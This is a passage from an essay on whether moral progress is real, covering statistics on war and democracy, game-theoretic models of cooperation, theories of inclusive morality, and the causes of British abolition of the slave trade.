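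The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the idea of a "long peace" after 1945 by simulation. He took the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, kept their starting dates, and gave each a size drawn at random from the 95 actual sizes. Repeating this produced many alternative histories in which the risk of a large war, defined as one that killed at least 26,625 people in battle, never changed. Only five such wars began in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003, but 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least that long and that peaceful. He estimates that the present pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be convincing evidence of change.

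If a real improvement would take another century to detect, failing to detect it now is very weak evidence that nothing has changed. Clauset says his results rule out only a dramatic shift.

Other researchers do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for dates at which the pattern of war sizes shifted. Their method splits the list of wars into periods only where describing each period separately improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty for the extra split. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also in the 1830s and 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026), an analysis that treated the starts of the two world wars as likely dates of change, also lends some support to a long peace, though its data end in 2007.

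A change around 1950 may have ended an unusually violent period rather than started an unusually peaceful one. Clauset's counts of large wars support this interpretation. These wars began about once every 10 years from 1823 to 1913, once every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939, and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The most recent rate is much lower than the one before it, but only slightly lower than the rate from 1823 to 1913.

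Pinker's case looks stronger if we divide war deaths by world population, which has grown enormously. Clauset objects that this makes almost any record of war look like a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The better measure depends on the question. Deaths per 100,000 people show how much danger war poses to the average person, and someone born today is in less danger than someone born in 1900 was. Counting the wars governments start is a better way to judge whether they have become less willing to fight.

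The rate at which states start conflicts has mostly risen since 1815. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that the median rate quadrupled between then and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside the jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half (*Only the Dead*, quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019). That fall was the only good news he found in two centuries of data (Mershon Center, *What's preventing the next world war?*, 2019). He also calculated that if people go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle.

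Some of that improvement has since reversed. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths, which implies a world total of roughly 153,000, or just under 2 per 100,000 people. That is well above Pinker's figure for early in the century, but far below the level of the Korean War. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that killings of civilians in one-sided attacks rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, mainly because of massacres in Sudan.

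So chance could account for the apparent decline of war. Even if the decline is real, it might not be a moral change, since nuclear weapons could have made leaders more frightened without making them better. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) links the fall in battle deaths to how often the word "anti-war" appears in books. But the analysis assumes that the two changed together, so it cannot show that a change in attitudes made wars smaller.

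### Democracy

Huemer points out that in 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Random change could have produced this large increase. If no country starts as a democracy, and a country without democracy is as likely to gain it as a country with democracy is to lose it, the share of democracies will rise from zero and settle at around half, close to the actual share of 49 per cent.

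The rest of the report is also hard to reconcile with a steady trend. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which produced it, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on things like fair elections, civil liberties and limits on the government's power, and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. When Nord and colleagues weight countries by population, the world's score peaks at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30 per cent, to its 1978 level. The plain average across countries has fallen by only 10 per cent since its peak in 2012, to its 1995 level. The population-weighted score has fallen further because several of the most populous countries, including India, have become less democratic. About 74 per cent of people now live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005.

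In 2005, 27 countries were becoming more democratic and 12 less so. In 2025, the figures were 18 and 44. A random walk with momentum would produce long runs like these, first in one direction and then in the other. Many countries that became democracies in the late twentieth century have since slipped back, so democracy has not lasted the way the abolition of slavery has. The world is still far more democratic than it was in 1800, and the recent decline could be a setback within a longer rise, but the figures so far do not favour that explanation over a random walk.

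### Surveyed values

Surveys of people's values come closest to the evidence Schwitzgebel wanted, though they cover decades rather than millennia. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) analysed survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. It found that countries' values had moved further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, though, had become more alike.

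If every culture is moving towards the same correct values, we would expect them to converge eventually. Cultures changing at random would move apart, and if neighbours influenced one another, they would form regions that agree internally but differ from other regions. The survey results therefore fit random change better than they fit worldwide progress towards the same values.

Growing differences between countries don't rule out a shared direction, because countries moving towards the same value at different speeds will move apart before they come together. Suppose two countries both start at 0 on tolerance and are heading for +0.8. One closes 3 per cent of the remaining distance each year and the other closes 1 per cent. After 40 years they will be 0.30 apart, and after 200 years only about 0.11. Forty years of surveys may cover only the period when the gap was still widening. To tell,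 researchers would need to check whether the countries that now lag are moving in the same direction as the others, and whether they keep doing so.

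## Can social forces improve morality without anyone intending it?

The fall in European homicide and the worldwide abolition of slavery probably did not happen by chance, but they need not have been caused by anyone's wish to make the world better. Philosophers have described several forces that could improve people's conduct while they pursue other aims, without help from God, a plan in nature or moral facts. The simplest is the benefit of cooperating with people one will meet again. Wright also relies on this benefit when he says that interdependence spreads cooperation.

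### When does cooperation pay?

In a simple example, two villages trade once a year, and each can deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single meeting, whatever the other does, a selfish village gains more by cheating. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two selfish villages therefore both cheat and gain 1 each, although they would have gained 3 each if both had been honest.

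This can change if the villages expect to meet again. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a village gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. It will be low if the village is impatient or doubts that there will be a next time. Suppose each village is honest until the other cheats, and from then on cheats every year. A village that stays honest gets

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

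A village that cheats now gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

A village does at least as well by being honest as by cheating if 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. A village that cheats gains 2 this year but loses 2 in every later year, so cheating stops being worthwhile once all the later years together matter as much as this one.

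Two selfish villages could therefore treat each other decently for centuries. But a high w does not guarantee this. If each village expects the other to cheat, neither gains by being honest alone, so mutual cheating can also last for centuries. The threat of punishment can keep bad customs going too. Buchanan and Powell cite models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve. In these models, punishment and other incentives stabilise norms that do the group no good.

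Honesty also depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. The 1 in the formula is what the cheat gets each year once the other village retaliates. If the victim is weaker, so that the cheat would still get 2, then w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds. If the cheat would still get 3 or more, no value of w below 1 is high enough. If the victim can do nothing, the cheat gets 5 every year, compared with 3 for honesty, so caring more about the future only makes exploitation more attractive. Infants, severely disabled people, animals and people not yet born are in this position unless someone defends them, and in this game a selfish bystander has no reason to do so.

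### Kitcher on altruism failures

Kitcher thinks morality began as a remedy for altruism failures. In the picture Buchanan and Powell report, early humans sat around the campfire and worked out rules to prevent costly conflicts. A hunter who would rather keep a whole carcass shares it because the rule requires him to and the others will be angry if he doesn't. He then acts as he would if he cared about them, which Kitcher calls behavioural altruism. For Kitcher, moral progress consists in replacing altruism failures with behavioural altruism. The people around the fire could have made this kind of progress just by trying to stop the fighting, without aiming at a better morality.

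Kitcher thinks something similar applies to the whole world today. Poor and oppressed people increasingly have access to technology for violent retaliation, so he doubts that gross inequality can last and concludes that wider moral concern is in everyone's interest. Buchanan and Powell reply that the costs of global inequality fall mostly on the poorest, who often cannot force a change by making life unpleasant enough for the rich. They also point out that many people now accept limits on how we may treat animals, although animals cannot retaliate and exploiting them is still profitable. Kitcher suggests that domestication has brought animals into a larger cooperative society. But a hen lays eggs even if its owner does not care about its interests, so needing the eggs gives the owner little reason to start caring.

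Buchanan and Powell conclude that basic rights for young children or disabled people would not count as moral progress on Kitcher's account. That may be too harsh. Someone who ignores a disabled child's wishes is failing in altruism even if the child can do nothing about it, so Kitcher could count an end to such neglect as progress. It is harder for him to explain why the neglect would end, because the pressure he describes comes from the harm that conflict causes, and people who cannot fight back cause little conflict.

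### Safety, threat and the moral circle

Buchanan and Powell's own theory is meant to explain this wider concern, which they call inclusivist morality. For example, many countries spend large sums on services for disabled people and the elderly, even when money is short, and enforce laws against cruelty to animals. Buchanan and Powell argue that natural selection could not have produced such concern directly, because early groups that refused to exploit animals or weaker neighbours would have lost out to groups that did. They also don't think it is an automatic by-product of older abilities such as empathy and reasoning, because people had those abilities for tens of thousands of years before extending their concern this far. Seeing distant suffering on television is not enough to produce it either, since in the Rwandan genocide the killers attacked most of their victims at arm's length,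 and many of the victims were their neighbours.

Buchanan and Powell compare exclusivist morality, which denies outsiders full moral concern, to the armour of the water flea. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect the chemical traces of predators while they are developing. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to grow, so a flea that grows it only in dangerous water does better than one that always grows it. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic. Buchanan and Powell think that people similarly develop exclusivist morality when they detect signs that outsiders threaten them with violence, exploitation, disease or competition for scarce resources. Like the armour, it has a drawback, because a group that distrusts all strangers misses chances to trade, marry and form alliances with them. Buchanan and Powell add that the response is a matter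 of degree, since a society can be inclusive in some ways and exclusive in others.

Such flexibility could have evolved only if our ancestors experienced both kinds of conditions, and Buchanan and Powell argue that they did. Early groups often fought over scattered resources, had no institutions to keep the peace between them, and risked catching diseases from strangers. But they also traded over long distances, married outside the group and made military alliances, which would have been difficult if they had feared every stranger.

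Buchanan and Powell call inclusivist morality a "luxury good". They mean that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved, not that people could do without it. Better farming makes sharing less of a sacrifice, medicine reduces the danger of infection, and markets give people a reason to deal peacefully with strangers. None of this requires anyone to intend moral progress, since a farmer, for example, may plant a better crop only to get a bigger harvest.

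Safety and wealth let people widen their moral concern but do not ensure that they will. Buchanan and Powell think people also need to use their "open-ended normativity", the ability to examine and revise their norms and act on the result. Their main example is the British campaign against slavery, which drew on rising prosperity, widespread literacy and a free press, but also on a great deal of deliberate persuasion. So only part of their theory describes moral progress that nobody intends.

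Their evidence for the theory is of several kinds:

- **Disease.** The evolutionary psychologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that people favour their own group more strongly in cultures with more infectious disease. Outbreaks such as the Mexican typhus epidemic of the early twentieth century and the recent Ebola epidemic have also made people in other countries favour harsh policies towards foreigners.
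- **Markets.** Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran an experiment in which one person proposed how to divide some money with a stranger, and neither got anything if the stranger refused. People from societies with developed markets made much fairer offers.
- **Hardship.** Racist and xenophobic behaviour increases in severe economic downturns, and distrust of other groups increases in war zones and failed states.
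- **Timing.** Widespread condemnation of slavery and concern for animals developed at roughly the same time as the British and western European economies became much more productive, from about 1750 onwards.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Countries with little infectious disease also tend to be richer and better governed, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. The market experiment involved strangers who might be trading partners. People already have a reason to treat such strangers fairly, because they may deal with them again, so the experiment is weak evidence about concern for those with nothing to trade. The hardship evidence is more useful because it concerns changes over time. It gives more support to the claim that threat makes people less inclusive than to the claim that safety makes them more inclusive.

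The theory is also hard to refute. If a safe, rich society stays exclusive, Buchanan and Powell can say its culture has not caught up with its circumstances. Their example is the American South, where herders from lawless regions brought a culture of honour and violent retaliation that long outlasted the need for it. If a safe society becomes exclusive, they can say its people wrongly believe they are in danger. Both explanations may be true, but a convincing test would have to measure how threatened people feel separately from how they treat outsiders.

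### How threat reverses progress

False beliefs about danger are important to the theory because people react to the threats they perceive. Buchanan and Powell think evolution has made us quick to perceive them. Suppose that trusting a dangerous stranger harms you 100 times as much as shunning a harmless one. You are then better off shunning all strangers if more than one in 101 is dangerous. People whose ancestors faced risks like these will often see threats that aren't there. They also tend to assume that all outsiders are like one who commits a violent act, though they don't generalise in the same way from an outsider's good deeds.

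Politicians can exploit this. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to plague-carrying rats and a deadly bacillus, which made people feel at risk of infection and made them see Jews as less than human. A teachers' manual told schools to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Eugenicists, who wanted to stop people they considered genetically inferior from having children, stirred up the same fears about members of their own societies. They compared such people to sewage in the water supply and calculated how much their descendants would cost the public.

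A false belief in danger can also come true. If one group treats another as an enemy, the other may respond in kind. Buchanan and Powell argue that this happened between nations before the Second World War. Leaders in Germany, Italy and Japan believed that nations must dominate or perish, and that they needed to control their own natural resources. By acting on this belief, these leaders created the dangerous world they had imagined. Their opponents found it hard to keep to their own principles in that world. The Allies bombed civilians in German and Japanese cities, and their propaganda dehumanised the enemy.

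These examples support the claim that fear makes people more likely to exclude outsiders. They also show a weakness in relying on unintended progress, since printing presses, schools and respect for experts can spread hatred as well as sympathy. Buchanan and Powell say that even if morality has recently moved towards justice in some respects, its path is "not inevitable or perhaps even probable".

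### Is safety enough?

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, agree that safety can reduce hostility, but deny that this is enough to make morality inclusive. If I stop fearing strangers, I may trade with them because I want what they have, yet still regard them as unimportant in themselves and ignore any who have nothing to offer. Buchanan and Powell admit that safety makes good relations between groups possible but not inevitable, while Persson and Savulescu think the problem is worse. Buchanan and Powell also claim that human altruism is tied to favouring one's own group, which would seem to rule out the wider concern they want to explain.

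Persson and Savulescu argue that altruism may have needed conflict between groups to evolve but can survive without it. Once groups cooperate, people can come to care about the outsiders who benefit them. This concern still leaves out those who benefit nobody. To extend concern to them, Persson and Savulescu rely on people choosing to imagine what others feel, on moral reasoning, and perhaps on drugs or other biomedical treatments that strengthen altruism. Buchanan and Powell rely on people examining and revising their norms. In both accounts, concern for the powerless depends on people thinking about how they ought to treat others, and better conditions only make this easier.

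In a generally admiring review of Buchanan and Powell's book, the philosopher Allan Gibbard asks why such thinking should lead to improvement. People can examine their norms and then change them for the worse. He suspects that much of the answer lies in the question "How would you feel if it were done to you?", but says we still need to know why and under what conditions that question moves people.

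The philosopher Hanno Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to people who think evolution has set narrow limits on human concern. If inclusive attitudes survive only in good conditions, they will fail in harsh ones, where they matter most. Sauer would rather build institutions that produce decent treatment whatever people feel. A hospital that gives beds to the sickest patients, for example, can treat a foreigner fairly even if the staff dislike foreigners. Such rules would make progress more secure, but people have to set them up and keep them in place. Persson and Savulescu similarly argue that voters are unlikely to support laws to help the global poor and future generations unless they already care about those people.

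In their review of Buchanan and Powell's book, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly raise a different worry, about what counts as progress. They cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships are "virtually necessary" for being very happy. The markets and large institutions that helped spread inclusive values may also have weakened families and local communities. If so, the same process could make people fairer to strangers while harming relationships that also matter morally. Brownstein and Kelly do not think this conflict is unavoidable, but it means a gain in inclusivity is not always a gain overall.

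Brownstein and Kelly also think Buchanan and Powell are wrong to dismiss theories of cultural evolution, which explain how norms and practices change as people pass them on. Campaigners who won famous victories could draw on knowledge, technology and institutions that earlier generations had built up over thousands of years without foreseeing how people would use them. Brownstein and Kelly do not see why a change must come from explicit moral reasoning to count as moral progress. In any case, theories of cultural evolution can include such reasoning as one source of new norms, which then spread or die out.

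### Does cultural evolution favour better norms?

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer uses cultural evolution to defend the bolder claim that social change is "biased in favor of moral improvement". His slogan, "things refuse to be mismanaged for long", appears in an 1841 essay by Ralph Waldo Emerson, and Parker later used almost the same words. Emerson thought the universe restored the balance, while Sauer attributes this to ordinary social processes.

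Each generation learns its norms from earlier ones and copies them imperfectly. Some of the resulting changes are random, but Sauer thinks others favour better norms. People are more willing to keep norms that benefit them, they copy societies that seem to be doing well, and they move to places where they expect better treatment. Rules that help nobody tend to disappear. Growing populations have to find ways for strangers to cooperate, and people who meet foreigners with different customs learn that their own are optional.

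One of Sauer's examples is the German trading town of Magdeburg. Under its medieval law, the authorities could no longer hold a man responsible for a murder his son had committed. More than 80 other cities copied Magdeburg's laws and institutions. Punishing only the murderer is fairer, and it is also a better deterrent because he cannot shift the punishment on to his family. A city that copied the law only to get rich and keep order would have become fairer as a side effect.

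People can even preserve a good practice without understanding it. Manioc roots contain cyanide, and the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon remove it by scraping, grating, washing and waiting for days. The poison acts so slowly that its effects would be hard to trace, but nobody needs to know what each step does. The practice survives because people are willing to do as their elders did. Sauer concludes that moral progress depends partly on conformity and obedience, which we often consider vices. But obedient people will also preserve cruel practices that they don't understand.

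Even a slight bias can have large effects over time. As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent of societies have a better norm, and that in each generation the ratio of societies with it to societies without it grows by 10 per cent. After about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, half of all societies will have it. The same calculation applies to a norm that helps a society conquer its neighbours. Norms spread this way when they give a society an advantage, so Sauer needs to show that treating people better usually does.

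His reason is that human interests help determine which norms survive. This is plausible where people are free to leave a bad society or change its rules, but less so where serfs are tied to the land or a government closes the border. Farm animals cannot leave a society or change its rules, so this process would help them only if people already cared about their interests.

Sauer also counts deliberate campaigns among the causes of moral progress. He argues that their overall effect is good because failed movements leave society much as it was, while successful ones change it. But that follows only if most successful movements are good, and some bad ones, such as fascism, have also succeeded.

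History before the last few centuries poses a further difficulty. Sauer himself says that most people were almost certainly better off as hunter-gatherers than in early civilisations, which brought drudgery, domination and disease. Those civilisations were much larger than the groups they replaced, and they spread, so for thousands of years population growth went with worse treatment for many people. Sauer replies that moral progress need not be steady. The economy also grew and technology advanced very slowly for most of history, and he suggests that morality may improve in a series of bursts, each starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. The historical record is consistent with this pattern, but also with a single burst that no others will follow.

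Sauer defends a tendency towards moral progress, not a guarantee of it, and the evidence for that tendency comes mostly from recent centuries. He says there are "no iron laws of progress" and that societies can get stuck on bad paths that are hard to leave. Some of his other remarks sound stronger, such as that moral progress "will occur" once there are intelligent creatures who can learn from one another and shape their surroundings, and that it is inconceivable that Denmark would bring back slavery. But if societies can get stuck, a bias towards improvement doesn't guarantee it, as in the earlier example of a society that could fall too far to climb back. Sauer complains that people who discuss such trends hardly ever say how reliable they would have to be, yet his own word "biased" would be correct even if improvement were only slightly more likely than decline.

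### What happens if conditions get worse?

In the repeated game, cooperation can collapse even if nobody's character changes. Suppose a war leads the two villages to think that, each year, there is only a 40 per cent chance they will trade again the next. Then w falls to 0.4, below the one half needed to sustain honesty, and both have reason to cheat immediately. Cooperation can also collapse if one village becomes so powerful that it no longer fears the other's retaliation. Kitcher's pressure towards wider concern would then weaken too, because the strong could ignore the weak with few consequences for themselves.

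On Kitcher's account, scarcity should give members of a group a stronger reason to respect one another's interests, because it makes quarrels more dangerous for a group that has to work together. Buchanan and Powell, by contrast, expect scarcity to make people more hostile to outsiders. Both could happen at once, as when a country at war rations food fairly among its citizens and interns foreigners.

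Buchanan and Powell expect exclusion to return if harsh conditions return or if enough people believe they have. They compare hostility to outsiders to the armour that a water flea grows in dangerous water. Persson and Savulescu object that a water flea keeps its armour even if the water becomes safe, while they think hostility lies dormant in safe times and is ready to return when people feel threatened. If people's attitudes were fixed as they grew up, like the armour, those raised in safety would stay inclusive through a crisis, and exclusion would spread mainly among their children. If Persson and Savulescu are right, adults can change within months. Buchanan and Powell also allow for change within a generation, and their examples of epidemics and economic downturns suggest that it can be quick.

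Brownstein and Kelly are surprised that Buchanan and Powell do not say more about climate change. If Buchanan and Powell's theory is right, climate change could be "an unmitigated disaster for moral progress", because extreme weather and social upheaval would make many people poorer and less safe, and make others feel threatened. Sauer is more hopeful. He expects wealthy countries with good institutions to cope better with disasters, though he accepts that a crisis can force societies to find new ways of cooperating and that only some will succeed. The others could recover by copying the successful societies, or their people could move there. But if one oppressive government ruled the whole world, nobody would have a better society to copy or escape to.

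## Did the end of the slave trade need people who set out to end it?

In the 1760s the economist Adam Smith, who hated slavery, thought it almost impossible that it would "ever be totally or generally abolished". According to Quillette's *The Father of Capitalism and the Abolition of Slavery* (2020), he expected societies to keep more slaves as they grew richer, because they could afford them. Yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and slavery is now illegal in every country. Many people campaigned for abolition, but that doesn't show that abolition depended on them. If slavery was going to end anyway, the campaigners affected only when and how it ended.

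Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, and Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, describe most of the main events:

- 1783: Quakers, members of a small Protestant sect, petitioned Parliament against the slave trade. Parliament quickly dismissed the petition.
- 1787: Campaigners in London, most of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the trade. The next year 11,000 people in Manchester, about a fifth of the town, signed a petition.
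- 1791: Enslaved people rose up in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. In Britain, a backlash against the French Revolution stalled the campaign.
- 1807: Parliament banned the trade, but not slavery itself.
- 1831–32: Enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica.
- 1833: Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire and to pay the owners £20 million. About a fifth of British men had signed petitions that year. The people it freed had to work as "apprentices" until 1838.
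- 1807–67: Britain used its navy, treaties, bribes and threats against other countries' slave trades. Brazil began enforcing a ban in 1850 and Cuba in 1867.

The rebels in Haiti and Jamaica were trying to end slavery too, or at least their own, so their revolts were as deliberate as the petitions. In Haiti they destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas before Britain banned the slave trade. The revolt in Jamaica also affected votes in Parliament. *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, reports that it helped convince members that slavery endangered the colonies. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) complains that MacAskill is interested in revolts mainly for their effect on other people's morals. The complaint is fair, because a revolt can free people or make slavery too dangerous to keep even if no slaveholder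 changes his mind. The philosopher Joshua Cohen argues that slavery's injustice helped to end it.

### Was slavery already in decline?

The best-known economic explanation comes from the historian Eric Williams. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's early industry. As industry grew, he said, the Caribbean sugar colonies became less profitable and less important to the British economy, and their trading privileges hindered manufacturers who wanted wider markets. On this account, Britain gave up slavery when it no longer needed it, and the campaigners mostly hastened the end.

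The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had acted against its own economic interest. British ships carried 52 per cent of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. According to Kaufmann and Pape, both shares were rising. The decline came after the ban, when sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter over 35 years while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had given up slavery because it no longer paid.

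Ending other countries' slave trades was also expensive. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's whole effort cost about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 British people died, mostly from disease. Most of the cost was trade that Britain gave up. It lost 0.55 per cent a year from the slave trade itself and the goods sold to slave traders, and another 0.54 per cent from lower exports to the British West Indies. These figures are uncertain because they depend on how much trade Britain would otherwise have had.

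The government's own spending is easier to measure. It came to about 0.14 per cent of national income a year, including the navy, the courts, diplomacy and the payment to slave owners. Rich countries gave a larger share in foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, at 0.23 per cent, not counting aid that recipients had to spend on the donor's goods. So the campaign was costly mainly because Britain gave up profitable trade.

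Many Britons opposed the slave trade knowing that ending it would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlery makers petitioned against it in 1789, although they expected to sell less to Africa as a result. But there were limits to what people would give up. For years Britain charged higher duties on foreign, slave-grown sugar than on sugar from its own colonies, and this difference cost consumers about £5 million a year. Parliament ended it in 1846, which let slave-grown sugar compete on equal terms.

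The naval patrols achieved less than their fame suggests. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols freed some 150,000 people and, at their height, took up over 14 per cent of the fleet. But by Kaufmann and Pape's figures, slavers shipped about 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, so the number freed equals only about 7 per cent of that four-decade total.

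Brazil's law of 1850 made much more difference. Britain had pressured Brazil by letting the Royal Navy seize Brazilian slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape count this kind of coercion when they attribute about 80 per cent of the end of the Atlantic trade to Britain. Gwee and Tan also studied votes in Parliament on whether to stop the naval patrols, and found that members voted to keep them mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

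This evidence refutes the claim that Britain abandoned a failing business, but not everything Williams wrote. According to the Economic History Society's *Slavery and Anglo-American capitalism revisited*, most recent studies find some truth in his view that slavery helped early British industry. Industry may also have helped to end slavery, though not in quite the way he thought.

Figueroa and Fouka compared more than 9,000 English parishes, using about 12,000 petitions from 1788 to 1833, and found that places that industrialised sent more petitions against slavery. An antislavery campaign might have attracted industrialists, so they used features that long predated the campaign, such as coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills, to predict where industry would grow. Among the signatories they could identify on a Manchester petition of 1806, manufacturers were the largest group and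 tended to sign early. In Parliament, manufacturers were more likely than other members to vote for terms that favoured the enslaved.

Manufacturers had little to lose from abolition, since only one of those in Parliament had links to plantations. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that they expected to gain from it either, because members' views on free trade did little to explain their votes. But in speeches on all subjects, manufacturers talked more than others about harm and fairness. Industrialisation seems to have given money and influence to people who already disliked slavery and could afford to oppose it, but they still had to use that influence. The study compares places within one country during a national campaign, so we can't tell from it whether industry would have produced a campaign where none existed.

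The campaigners were lucky as well. Many were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God would punish the country for slavery and other sins. The three largest Dissenting churches included only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807 and 6 per cent by the mid-1830s. Dissenters had influence beyond their numbers because the main parties were often evenly matched and needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape think that without this luck Britain would almost certainly not have sacrificed so much to end the trade.

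### Could abolition have failed to happen?

Brown thinks the start of a movement against slavery was the least likely part of the story. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he says many people had long seen slavery as wrong but thought it was how the world worked. He compares them to people today who know killing animals for food is cruel but eat meat anyway. Few people in the British Empire had a reason to raise the subject, because almost everyone except the enslaved benefited from slavery.

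In Brown's account, the American Revolution changed this. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, while the British blamed American planters, so both sides treated slavery as blameworthy. After losing the war, members of the British elite asked what had gone wrong with their empire. Opposing slavery became a way to show virtue, and signing a petition required little sacrifice from most people in Britain. Evangelicals and Quakers could also use the cause to advance their other aims. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, their slaveholders would have had more political influence, and Parliament would have been more afraid of angering them.

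Brown thinks success became far more likely once there was a movement. Campaigners kept up the pressure for almost fifty years and could take advantage of political changes that had little to do with slavery. The short-lived government that came to power in 1806 included several opponents of the trade. In 1832 a reform of Parliament brought in members more willing to end slavery itself.

Wyman-McCarthy (2023) points out in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill draws a similar conclusion but gives more weight to the campaigners' choices. MacAskill cites the historian Michael Taylor, who thinks emancipation might have stalled if it had not come by 1838, because two leading campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, had died by then. Another leader, Fowell Buxton, reportedly said in 1824 that he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years. MacAskill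 concludes that widespread legal slavery could have lasted until today.

Brown believes slavery could have continued well into the twentieth century, but says nobody can know what would have happened without the abolitionist movement. He considers Thomas Clarkson its most important organiser, but thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, a different movement might still have formed.

Brown and MacAskill reject the usual objection that industrialisation would have ended slavery sooner or later by replacing much of the work that slaves did. They argue that it would have made slavery less common without ending it. Farmers in the American South did not widely harvest cotton by machine until after the Second World War. Cheap machinery also does not remove other reasons for owning people. Slaves have worked as servants, craftsmen, soldiers and officials, and many owners have kept them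 for sex or as a sign of wealth.

Another version of the reply is that people come to care more about freedom and cruelty as they get richer and better educated. Brown rejects this because the richest countries of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. But those countries were much poorer and less educated than rich countries are now, so we can learn little from them about what modern wealth would do.

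Nazi Germany is a better test because it was highly industrialised. MacAskill reports that it used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and that at the peak they made up about a quarter of the workforce. An industrial economy can therefore use forced labour on a huge scale, though this doesn't show that legal slavery would have survived there in peacetime.

To tell whether industrialisation made abolition likely, we would ideally compare several industrial societies that developed without influencing one another and see whether most of them abolished slavery. No such societies exist. France had early critics of slavery, but the founder of its abolition society got the idea after visiting London and meeting Clarkson. Brown says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure, but this overlooks the rebels in Haiti. He also thinks Massachusetts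 might have outlawed slavery even without the American Revolution.

The shortage of independent cases after 1807 is weak evidence that abolition was unlikely, because Britain was pressing other countries to end their slave trades. We can't tell which of them would have acted later if Britain had left them alone. The period before 1787 is more informative. Slavery existed in most large societies for thousands of years, and Brown knows of no earlier movement to abolish it altogether. People criticised slavery for much of that time, so it is hard to believe that moral insight alone would have ended it. But we can learn little from this period about industrial societies, because none existed yet.

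Abolition could have been almost certain in the long run and still not have happened by now. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each thirty-year generation from 1787 onwards had a 10 per cent chance of producing a movement that ended slavery. The chance that none had succeeded by about now, eight generations later, would be 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. If slavers had gone on shipping 525,000 people a decade for even one more generation, they would have taken almost 1.6 million more across the Atlantic.

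### Why argument might not be enough

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that moral change needs campaigns because people with power often don't have to answer to those they have power over, and this makes the powerful morally blind. For example, a planter can go on believing that his slaves are content, because the belief suits him and they can't safely contradict him. He can dismiss a philosopher's argument against slavery on the grounds that the philosopher has never run a plantation. But if his slaves revolt and burn down his sugar works, he will find it much harder to believe that they are content.

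According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson thinks "contentious politics", including social movements and even violent resistance, can unsettle norms that people take for granted. It can start a real collective discussion when argument would only lead people to defend what they already do. She uses British abolition and the American civil rights movement as examples.

Brown's account raises a difficulty for this, because many Britons already believed that slavery was wrong and needed a reason to act more than they needed convincing. But people can know something and still avoid thinking about it, which may be a mild form of the blindness Anderson describes. Abolitionists distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed 454 people packed into its hold, which made the cruelty of the trade harder to ignore.

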